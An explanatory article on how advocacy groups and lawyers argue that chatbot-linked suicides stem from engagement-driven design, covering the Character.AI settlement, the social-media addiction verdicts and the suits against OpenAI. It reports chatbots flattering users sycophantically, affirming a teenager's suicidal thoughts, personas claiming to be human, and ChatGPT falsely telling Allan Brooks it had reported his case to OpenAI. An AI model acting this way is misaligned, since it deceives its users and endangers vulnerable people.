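# How tech-accountability groups explain chatbot-linked suicides as failures of engagement-driven design

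## The three groups and the social-media argument they started from

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Companies sell companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, as a friend, partner or fictional character, and general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, for any task. Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued makers of both kinds, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide.

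Three American organisations have done much to shape how those families argue in court and how the public understands the deaths: the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Justice Law Project (Tech Justice Law since 2026) and the Social Media Victims Law Center. They blame engagement-driven design. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, and design is engagement-driven when a company makes choices because they keep people using it, whether or not that serves them. Campaigners and lawyers first made this argument about Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and American juries began to rule on it in 2026.

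### Who they are and who pays them

The Center for Humane Technology is an advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded it, and Camille Carlton works on its policy. It makes media for a general audience and campaigns for new laws. Its mission statement, on Charity Navigator's *Center for Humane Technology*, includes applying liability and duties of care to AI. According to tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*, it took in $3.58 million in the year to June 2024, 92% of it from contributions, and spent $6.33 million. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology* lists 61 grant-makers between 2020 and 2025. The largest is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation at $1.9 million, followed by the Lavin Family Foundation and George Soros's Foundation to Promote Open Society at $1 million each. The Silicon Valley foundation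 passes on money for private donors, so knowing its name isn't enough to identify the original donors.

Meetali Jain, a human-rights lawyer, founded the Tech Justice Law Project in 2023. In a press release, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) called itself a "strategic litigation and advocacy organization", meaning that it picks cases for the legal rules they might establish as well as for the client. Tech Justice Law Project's undated page *Donate Now* describes the group as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog, though Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team* now lists the group's own board of directors.

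The Social Media Victims Law Center is a private law firm. Matthew Bergman spent 30 years suing asbestos companies before he founded it in 2021, after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked the company's internal research on harm to children. The firm counts nearly 2,000 families as clients and works on contingency, so clients pay no fee unless it recovers money. This gives the firm a direct financial stake in courts accepting the argument, which could bias its accounts of its own victories.

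The three groups were allies before any chatbot case existed. In December 2023 Bergman's firm wrote a brief for Harris's organisation defending a California law on the design of online services for children. The Center for Humane Technology's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Brief* (2023) put Instagram, YouTube and ChatGPT under one heading, "Advanced Digital Technology", and argued that the law regulated product design, not speech, and that the outputs of AI systems are not speech. Ten months later Bergman and Jain were both representing Megan Garcia, the mother who brought the first chatbot-suicide suit.

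### From attention to attachment

A social network is free to use and sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people look at it. Managers therefore judge their product teams by engagement metrics. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, signed by her lawyers Jain and Bergman, Garcia listed the usual ones: daily or monthly active users, session length (how long a person stays each time) and sessions per user. When a team paid to raise those numbers tests two versions of a feed, it keeps whichever one holds people longer. Over thousands of tests, the product fills up with features that make it hard to put down. Some users, many of them children, then lose sleep, withdraw from other people or fall ill, and by this point, the argument goes, the company could have foreseen the harm.

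Infinite scroll is the standard example. It loads more posts whenever the reader nears the bottom of the feed, which removes the chance to stop that the end of a page would give.

On this argument, a company can harm children without anyone there wanting to. Bergman's lawyers go further and allege deliberate design. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* describes their "addiction theory", which is that companies deliberately engineered infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications to drive compulsive use in the young. The account of how the business works is easy to believe. The dispute is over whether heavy use causes illness, because teenagers who are already depressed may also scroll more, and a correlation between use and illness doesn't show which causes the other.

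Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, then applied the argument to chatbots. In *Echo Chambers of One*, its podcast host Daniel Barcay said that social media companies competed for attention and removed stopping cues to get it. Chatbot companies have the same incentive, he argued, but their product talks back, so they try to hold users through a relationship, in "a race for our affection and even our intimacy".

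In this account, the harm comes from two kinds of design choice. Anthropomorphic design makes a chatbot seem like a person, through features such as a first-person voice, expressed feelings and a persona. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of being accurate or protective. Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher and Barcay's guest, thought the combination could be worse than the like-minded groups that social media is accused of producing. Users who are each alone with a machine that always agrees end up, in her phrase, in "bubbles of one".

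Jain is blunter. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), she said chatbots cause more severe harm than social media, and do so faster. About 250 people had contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harms they attributed to chatbots. At their worst, some had used them for 10, 12 or even 16 hours a day. These people were looking for a lawyer, so their accounts can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are among a product's users. The accounts also can't show what would have happened to the same people without the product.

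The social-media argument is harder to apply to chatbots because their makers have a less obvious financial reason to prolong use. Instagram earns more advertising revenue from each extra minute, but a ChatGPT subscriber pays the same fee for one hour or ten, and every reply costs the company money in computing power. Garcia's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee suggest some reasons chatbot makers might still want longer conversations: they want the data, children who use a product constantly grow into adults who do, and advertising is on its way into chatbots (Character.AI had already introduced some). These motives are plausible, but they are less directly tied to minutes of use than Instagram's advertising revenue is. Barcay also conceded that models may learn to tell people what they want to hear without anyone intending it, which fits badly with an argument about deliberate choices.

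### Why the lawyers sue over design

Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for content their users post. A mother who sues Instagram because strangers' posts harmed her daughter will probably lose before trial. If she gets past Section 230, she still faces a First Amendment defense, because posts are speech and a company's selection of them often is too.

Suing over the product is an attempt to avoid both. The precedent is *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which parents sued after a fatal high-speed car crash, blaming a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not bar their claim, because it concerned what Snap had built, not what anyone had posted. Product liability law, which holds makers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, offers several ways to make such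 a claim.

A design defect is a flaw in how every unit of a product was designed, as opposed to a manufacturing error in one unit. California has two tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. For infinite scroll, the question is what ordinary users, or their parents, assume about a feed. The test suits products people can judge from everyday experience, so it is hard to apply to claims that depend on how an algorithm works. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and likely the danger was, and whether a safer alternative was feasible and at what cost. Infinite scroll is a good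 target for a plaintiff under this test because the alternative, a page with a bottom or a button marked "more", costs almost nothing to build.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether the maker told users of a danger it knew or should have known about, not on whether the feature itself was defective. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have built and run the product this way. In all of these claims, the plaintiff must also prove that the alleged failure caused harm to a particular person.

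The companies reply, with some justification, that infinite scroll holds people only when the content interests them. That content is other people's speech, so a claim about the feature is partly a claim about the content. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube made this argument throughout the trial in Los Angeles, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

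### What happened when social media companies were sued this way

That trial was the first of its kind. The plaintiff, whom the court called K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Bergman represents her, according to Lewis & Clark Law School, where he teaches, but another lawyer, Mark Lanier, led the case at trial. Her suit was one of many in a California coordinated proceeding, which puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge. Snap settled days before the trial, and TikTok settled on the morning jury selection was due to start, both for undisclosed sums. Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial.

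On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and added punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) lists the punitive damages as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with the plaintiff on every question.

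The Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles' *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven questions. In the first two, jurors decided that YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating its platform and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concern failure to warn: whether YouTube knew or should have known of a danger to minors, whether it should have known that users would not realise the danger, whether it failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable operator would have warned, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. None concerns a design defect, so the jurors never applied either of California's tests for one. They also decided nothing about Section 230. Whether the statute protects companies' design choices is a point of law for judges, although Bergman's firm presents the verdict as reinforcing the theory that it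 does not. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. The verdict shows that a jury can find the causal argument convincing in one person's case, but its legal basis is still open to challenge.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a far larger penalty on Meta, $375 million. The state had sued under consumer-protection law, alleging that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. A state suing over deception doesn't have to show that an app made a particular child ill, so the New Mexico verdict supports the families' theory less than the size of the penalty suggests.

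No federal jury has ruled on the school districts' version of the argument. A judge had chosen a suit by the Breathitt County schools in rural Kentucky as the test case for some 1,200 others, and the trial was due to begin in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the district wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year mental-health programme. All four defendants settled in May. The settlements totalled about $27 million, according to records later released under Kentucky's open-records laws and reported in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. Meta's share was $9 million, Snap's and TikTok's were $8 million each, and YouTube's was a little over $2 million. The total is more than the district's annual budget but less than half of what it had asked for.

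The largest sum came in August, a week into a federal trial brought by state attorneys general. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and Texas more than $1 billion separately, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta's firm obligation to the main group of states is $12.19 billion over ten years. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that the rest falls due only if rival platforms accept similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the deal was subject to court approval. The states' claims were about consumer protection and children's privacy, not product liability. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth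 Social Media Harms* (2026).

The terms are more interesting than the money because they directly cap engagement, which the groups say companies should stop maximising. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. In October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints repeat the social-media claims but now cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as the means of building dependency.

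### Where the comparison breaks

Instagram carries other people's posts, but the company's own model writes the replies from ChatGPT or a Character.AI persona. This partly helps the families, because legal protection for content that users post is a poor fit for text that no other user wrote. But they also lose the clean separation between design and content that made infinite scroll such a convenient example, since a lawyer can describe an endless feed without mentioning a single post in it. Explaining what a chatbot allegedly did to a suicidal teenager requires quoting what it wrote.

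Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, accepts this more or less openly. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* starts from the premise that conduct which would be illegal or dangerous in a human being should not get immunity because software carried it out. Nearly all of a chatbot's conduct is talk, so free speech becomes the main defence, whereas in the social-media cases it was secondary to Section 230. A chatbot company can argue that the First Amendment protects its model's words, and the families' lawyers need a court to accept some version of what they wrote for Harris's organisation in 2023, that such outputs are not speech.

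## The Character.AI case, October 2024 to January 2026

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and died by suicide ten months later. In Bergman, Jain and colleagues' *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he fell in love with a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that he lost sleep, quit his school basketball team and withdrew to his room. A therapist who did not know he used Character.AI saw him five times in late 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. In his last exchange with the chatbot, moments before his death, it urged him to "come home".

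Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Tech Policy Press reports that her lawyers filed an amended complaint on November 9, which may be why the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* wrongly dates the suit to November. The defendants were Character Technologies, the company behind the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both men had worked before starting the company.

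Bergman's firm and Jain's organisation represented Garcia. Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices* lists the Center for Humane Technology as expert consultant. The Center's staff researched the app's design, taught the lawyers how the technology worked, helped shape the public message, and took the case to policymakers, including the European Commission. By June 2025 the Center had counted more than 150 media stories. It therefore comments on the case as part of Garcia's team, not as an outside expert.

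### Four complaints about the design

Character.AI's personas imitated people closely. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and displayed the three dots that a messaging app shows while someone types. Many insisted they were human when users asked, beneath a small notice that everything they wrote was made up. In Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Harris's interview with Jain and Carlton, Carlton described chatbots that apologised for a slow reply because they had been having dinner. She called this unnecessary. Garcia's lawyers said it had a commercial purpose, because people who half believe in a character talk to it for longer and reveal more, and the company keeps the text. That explanation is too quick, because people come to Character.AI for role-play, and a Daenerys who didn't talk like a person would be no use to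 them. The lawyers had better evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In a paper they co-wrote while still at Google, Shazeer and De Freitas had acknowledged that people bring social expectations to humanlike chatbots even when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

Sewell's conversations with several characters became sexual, although he had mentioned his age. His mother's lawyers alleged that the company used sex to hook adolescents and then trained its model on the results. They ran tests to show that the model, not users' instructions, was responsible. A tester registered as a 13-year-old created a character with an instruction never to kiss anyone, but it did so within a few exchanges. In another test, with a character the app recommended, the tester wrote 80 words and the chatbot wrote 4,135. About two hours of testing by one side's lawyers can't show how often this happened to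 real children. The lawyers also conceded that users could edit a chatbot's replies and that some messages in Sewell's account carry an "edited" label, so a jury would have had to work out who wrote what.

Until about July 2024, app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children of 12. One tester registered with a birth date exactly 13 years earlier, which the lawyers said the industry recognises as a likely lie. The company allegedly kept its checks weak because children's conversations are scarce. Jain told Harris that these conversations contain children's innermost thoughts and feelings, so the data "comes with premium value". The rating rose to 17 and over at about the time Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire its founders. Jain suspected that the company was cleaning up because of the deal, but called this conjecture.

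The business motive is least convincing as an explanation of how the app responded to a crisis, the complaint closest to Sewell's death. Jain said the lawyers could find no message telling Sewell to seek help when he wrote about suicide. The chatbot sometimes discouraged him from suicide and sometimes brought the subject up again. Garcia's lawyers blamed programming that makes characters pursue a conversation as a person would, and argued that even harmful conversations were useful to the company as data. But a user's death ends the supply of data and invites a lawsuit. At most, the motive explains why the company spent too little on safeguards. The company had a filter for sexual text, which interrupted one test eight times, so a similar filter for talk of suicide was probably feasible. Its absence could as easily have resulted from haste as from a plan to keep users on the app.

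### Conversations as training data

In the social-media cases, the motive was advertising. Garcia's lawyers wrote that Character.AI did not appear to be trying to make money that way, although one paragraph refers to "advertisers who benefit", probably a leftover from an earlier suit. Subscriptions couldn't explain the business either. By the lawyers' figures, the app cost about $30 million a month to run and brought in about $1.4 million from some 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each. To break even, the company would have needed three million subscribers or a monthly price of about $215. Yet investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, before it had any meaningful revenue.

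The lawyers concluded that much of the value lay in the conversations. Character.AI had described a "closed-loop strategy" in which it trained its own language model, ran its characters on that model, and trained it further on what users wrote. Longer conversations provide more examples of how people talk and what keeps them talking. A better model then attracts more users, who provide more conversations, and a larger company will pay for the model. In a press release carried by Content Engine when the groups brought a second suit, in Texas, Carlton accused AI developers of a reckless race for more users and for data "to improve their models". The Center for Humane Technology presents this as part of a race to AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

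Harris gave a simpler explanation in the interview. A start-up that has raised $150 million at a billion-dollar valuation has to justify that valuation quickly, so it signs up as many users as it can and keeps them as long as possible. It would have the same incentive even if it threw every conversation away. Both motives lead to the same product, so no one can tell from the product's design which one drove the company.

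The evidence for the data motive was circumstantial. The lawyers pleaded much of it "on information and belief", meaning that they suspected it but could not yet prove it, and they admitted that they could not be certain what the data was worth. After the Google deal, Character.AI stopped building its own models and began adapting open ones, which was odd if its main asset was a stream of training data. The lawyers could reply that Google now benefited from the data. Internal documents might have resolved the question, and the lawyers expected to get them in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

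### What Judge Conway decided

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before that stage. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed in her *Order* (2025), issued in May. She made no finding about what Character.AI had done or why Sewell died.

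Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices were the missing age checks and reporting tools, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content. She classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, but reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

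Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this line "illusory" because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the mannerisms, since "Uhm" is part of what the chatbot says. He is less persuasive about age checks, which a lawyer can describe without quoting any messages. Goldman argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites, which weakens his point.

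Conway first allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. The company still had to show that a language model's output is speech. Conway wrote that it had offered comparisons with video-game characters and social media without explaining why they held. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

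That left the question open. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* wrongly states that the judge found chatbot outputs to lack the human intent that speech requires. She even agreed with the defendants that Garcia's lawyers had taken their intent requirement from a test for expressive conduct, such as flag-burning, and not from the law on words.

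Google argued that it had only invested in Character.AI and sold it computing services. Conway let two theories against it proceed. The first was that Google had supplied a component of the product, because the founders allegedly built the underlying model at Google. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, because its own researchers had warned about the technology and it then provided computing tailored to Character.AI's needs. Conway was stricter about the claim over user data, which the groups favour as an explanation of the companies' motive. Garcia could claim that Google had unjustly enriched itself if it had received Sewell's data directly, but not if it had only gained access to models trained on that data.

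Shazeer and De Freitas had objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on that point, after which the founders could object again. The Center for Humane Technology's case study therefore overstates the result when it says Conway "pierced the corporate veil", which would mean making the founders answerable for their company's acts. Conway had found only that the allegations could conceivably support doing so.

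### The free-speech objection

AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes Character.AI's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company added that if Garcia won the changes she wanted, its other users would lose conversations they had a right to have. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, complained in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway had performed "only a cursory analysis". Goldman thought it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He also noted that Conway had not discussed an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims against the game platform Roblox on First Amendment grounds.

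Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) summarises the two answers Garcia's lawyers gave. They argued that the First Amendment does not protect a machine's predictive text, and that even if it did, the protection would not extend to outputs like those Sewell received. The second answer is safer because, if no chatbot output were speech, a state could punish a company for chatbot output critical of the governor, and few judges will want to allow that. A court could instead accept that the words are speech and still ask whether the company took reasonable care with a child.

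A higher court might have resolved this, but defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In June 2025, the digital-rights groups CDT and EFF urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal (*Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025). No appeals court ruled on the question before the case ended.

### Age limits, a new law and a settlement

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would identify users under 18 and stop them from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bergman told reporters that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Garcia's complaint had listed an adults-only product among the safer designs available, so after the announcement the company would have struggled to argue that such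 a product was unworkable. The new limit still depended on the company's ability to tell who was under 18. The decision is also weak evidence of motive, since a business that valued teenagers' data might still give it up once the lawsuits cost more than the data was worth.

That same month California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had supported. Since January 2026 it has required operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue. These rules address much of Garcia's complaint about design, but they don't restrict training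 on children's conversations, the alleged motive for that design. An earlier draft would have barred reward features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision.

On January 7, 2026, a court filing disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported, and the terms were not available. Bergman had represented the plaintiffs in all five cases, according to KEYT, and declined to comment. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Bergman had accused Character.AI fifteen months earlier of refusing to provide "even basic protections", but about a week after the settlement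 was announced, his firm and the company issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety.

The families had good reasons to avoid years of litigation, but settling left the argument untested because no jury decided whether the app had harmed Sewell. Social-media companies were weeks away from a jury trial at the time, as Miller (2026) pointed out in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, and that jury went on to decide whether their products had harmed a particular young woman. Sewell's decline began after he started using the app, which fits his mother's account, but a boy who was already struggling might also have sought out a chatbot. Jain told Harris that nobody on her side disputed that other factors may have played a part. A trial would have put the therapist, the full conversations and the company's records before a jury.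 The settlement also ended any chance of an appeal in the case, so Conway's order remains a trial judge's preliminary view, which lawyers can cite but no other court has to follow.

Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character.AI and its founders, as the state's *Complaint* records, and a state doesn't need a bereaved family's consent to go to trial. Jain's organisation had already turned to a much larger product, joining the suit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI in August 2025.

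## The ChatGPT cases, August 2025 to December 2026

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT for homework help in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, in the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The lawyers' earlier arguments had concerned an app that sold chatbot companions, whereas OpenAI marketed ChatGPT, which had more than 700 million weekly users, as a way to get answers and be more productive.

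Edelson PC, a firm known for suing technology companies, led the case. According to Tech Justice Law's press release, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Jain's organisation was co-counsel and the Center for Humane Technology supplied technical expertise. The Center also helped shape the public message at the launch. Bergman's firm did not represent the Raines. By mid-November, Jain and Bergman had told a California court, in a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), that Jain's organisation was "no longer counsel" for the Raines.

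In its case study of the suit, the Center for Humane Technology argued that harm from a general-purpose chatbot showed the problem was systemic. Character.AI could be a special case, since a company that sells attachment will have some users who get too attached. If a chatbot used for homework has the same effect, the fault is more likely to lie in how companies build chatbots in general. But a case against ChatGPT is also harder to win. Jurors applying California's risk-benefit test would have far more benefit to weigh against the danger. And among 700 million users, some will die by suicide after using ChatGPT whether or not it had any effect on them.

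### From homework helper to confidant

The Raines alleged that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to engage users above all else, mainly by constantly validating them. In their account, the chatbot was sycophantic and affirmed whatever he told it, including his bleakest thoughts. Its memory carried what he had confided into later conversations, so it seemed to know him well. Its follow-up questions invited another message, and its human-like language made all of this feel like care. Over several months, they said, ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, assured him that he did not owe his parents survival, and on his last night gave him practical instructions.

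Each of these features has an ordinary use. A student, for example, wants a tutor that remembers last week's problem and asks whether the answer made sense. The Raines' stronger argument is that the features stayed on when the conversation turned to self-harm. The Center for Humane Technology wrote that the number of self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold while ChatGPT continued to respond. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds that OpenAI allegedly had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If the family can prove this, a safer design was available and OpenAI was already using it to protect copyright holders.

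OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and the families' lawyers say it compressed months of safety testing into one week to get ahead of Google's Gemini. The Raines said they expected to show that OpenAI's own safety team objected and that Ilya Sutskever, one of its leading researchers, resigned over the release. Jay Edelson accused the company of putting "market share over safety". Carlton said companies were racing to "monetize user attention and intimacy".

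This fills a gap in the social-media comparison. Since ChatGPT's subscribers pay a flat fee, the wish to increase minutes of use is a weak explanation for the company's behavior. The wish to gain and keep users is a better one, because a company competing for investment needs to show that it has more users than its rivals and that they come back. But competition for market share explains haste more directly than it explains flattery. A company can rush out a model without knowing how it will treat a suicidal teenager, which is a different failing from designing the model to keep him using it.

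In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint, adding allegations that bear more closely on intent. They said OpenAI's 2022 guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly issued new guidelines that required it not to change the subject or quit the conversation. In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden topics and instead told the model to take care in risky situations.

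Written instructions are better evidence of a deliberate choice than a model's tone, which may be an accident of training. They are weaker evidence of OpenAI's reason for the choice, because crisis counsellors also try to keep a suicidal person talking, and a flat refusal might leave someone feeling more alone. But unlike a counsellor, ChatGPT could not send help. OpenAI's internal discussion of the change would be better evidence of its reasons than either side's interpretation.

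### What 1,275 mentions can show

By the Raines' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, about six times as often as he did (213 times). That ratio became one of the best-known facts about the case.

The count supports part of their argument. The subject came up repeatedly, the chatbot didn't steer away from it, and a company that could search the text for one word had the means to notice. But the ratio alone can't establish that ChatGPT was pushing suicide on him, because chatbots write much more than their users do. In one of the tests that Garcia's lawyers ran on Character.AI, the chatbot produced about fifty words for every word the tester typed. If ChatGPT wrote just six words for each of Adam's, a ratio of six to one would mean that both used the word at the same rate.

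Referrals to help also raise the count, since the American crisis line has "suicide" in its name, but they probably don't explain much of it. OpenAI says there were more than 100 referrals. Subtracting one mention for each of 100 referrals leaves 1,175, and the ratio is still five and a half to one. Each referral would have to contain the word ten or eleven times to close the gap. A better measure, which anyone with the full transcripts could calculate, would compare mentions per thousand words on each side, leave out the referrals, and record who raised the subject each time.

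### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company calling the death "a tragedy" and saying that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. Besides the referrals, OpenAI relied on Adam's having told the chatbot that he had serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

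The serious part of this defence is Adam's history. He had had suicidal thoughts for years and might have died without ChatGPT, and chat logs can't show whether he would have. But his parents need to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the sole cause. The history also hurts OpenAI's case because Adam told ChatGPT about it, so the product had a record of how vulnerable he was.

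The terms of use are a much weaker argument. A clause forbidding conversations about suicide doesn't protect a child who is already having one. Makers also generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, and it is foreseeable that a teenager will tell a chatbot he uses for homework that he wants to die.

OpenAI had itself weakened the point about referrals. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged in a post called "Helping people when they need it most" that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A hundred referrals over several months are less reassuring if the safeguards were failing in the longest chats, which engagement-driven design is supposed to produce. But the post describes the weakening of safety training as a technical failure and doesn't suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted it.

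### Seven suits and a wider claim

On November 6, 2025, Bergman's firm and Jain's organisation filed seven suits of their own against OpenAI and Altman, all in California state courts. The Lanier Law Firm, whose founder later tried the Los Angeles social-media case, joined them in the suit brought by Zane Shamblin's parents. The press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) gives the families' account of each user.

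| User | Age | Early use of ChatGPT | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin, Texas | 23 | Coursework, career plans, recipes | Died by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey, Georgia | 17 | Everyday questions, schoolwork | Died by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking, Florida | 26 | Coping with anxiety and suicidal thoughts | Died by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti, Oregon (suit by his wife, Kate Fox) | 48 | Planning a community sanctuary | Delusions; died by suicide |
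| Jacob Irwin, Wisconsin | 30 | Reading about physics | Mania and psychosis; hospital care |
| Hannah Madden, North Carolina | 32 | Writing and translation | Spiritual delusions; debt and eviction |
| Allan Brooks, Ontario | 48 | Recipes and emails | Delusion of a mathematical discovery |

Six of the seven were adults, which changed the argument a good deal. Much of Garcia's case had concerned age, and Character.AI could respond by shutting minors out of open-ended chat. An age limit would not have helped Brooks, who was 48, had a steady job and, according to his lawyers, had no history of mental illness. He claims that the product made him dependent and then delusional. Irwin and Madden, neither of whom died, make roughly the same claim.

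Brooks's case is the most useful of the seven for testing what sycophancy can do, because he kept asking for a reality check and so was not obviously looking for flattery. He came to believe he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the most advanced security systems. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was telling him the truth, and it allegedly reassured him every time. When he finally stopped believing this, he asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, and it falsely told him it had. A support agent at the company later wrote to him about "a critical failure in the safeguards".

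Shamblin started using ChatGPT in October 2023. Before the release of GPT-4o, when he asked it how it was doing, it replied that it was only a computer program and had no feelings. After the release, his parents say, it used slang and endearments and told him it loved him. The new model is a plausible cause because the user was the same, but Shamblin's own state was also changing, and chatbots tend to match their users' tone.

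Other details fit the engagement explanation less well. According to the press release, all seven began by using ChatGPT for general help before the exchanges turned darker, but the same release says Enneking turned to it because he was already struggling with suicidal thoughts. His family describes a broken promise of help near the end of his life. ChatGPT allegedly told him that reports to the authorities were usually reserved for imminent, specific plans. He then gave it specifics and waited for hours, but nobody came. Ceccanti had quit ChatGPT for the second time shortly before he died. OpenAI can argue that this breaks the causal chain, though his wife can point to his first attempt to quit, when he suffered withdrawal symptoms and a breakdown that put him in hospital.

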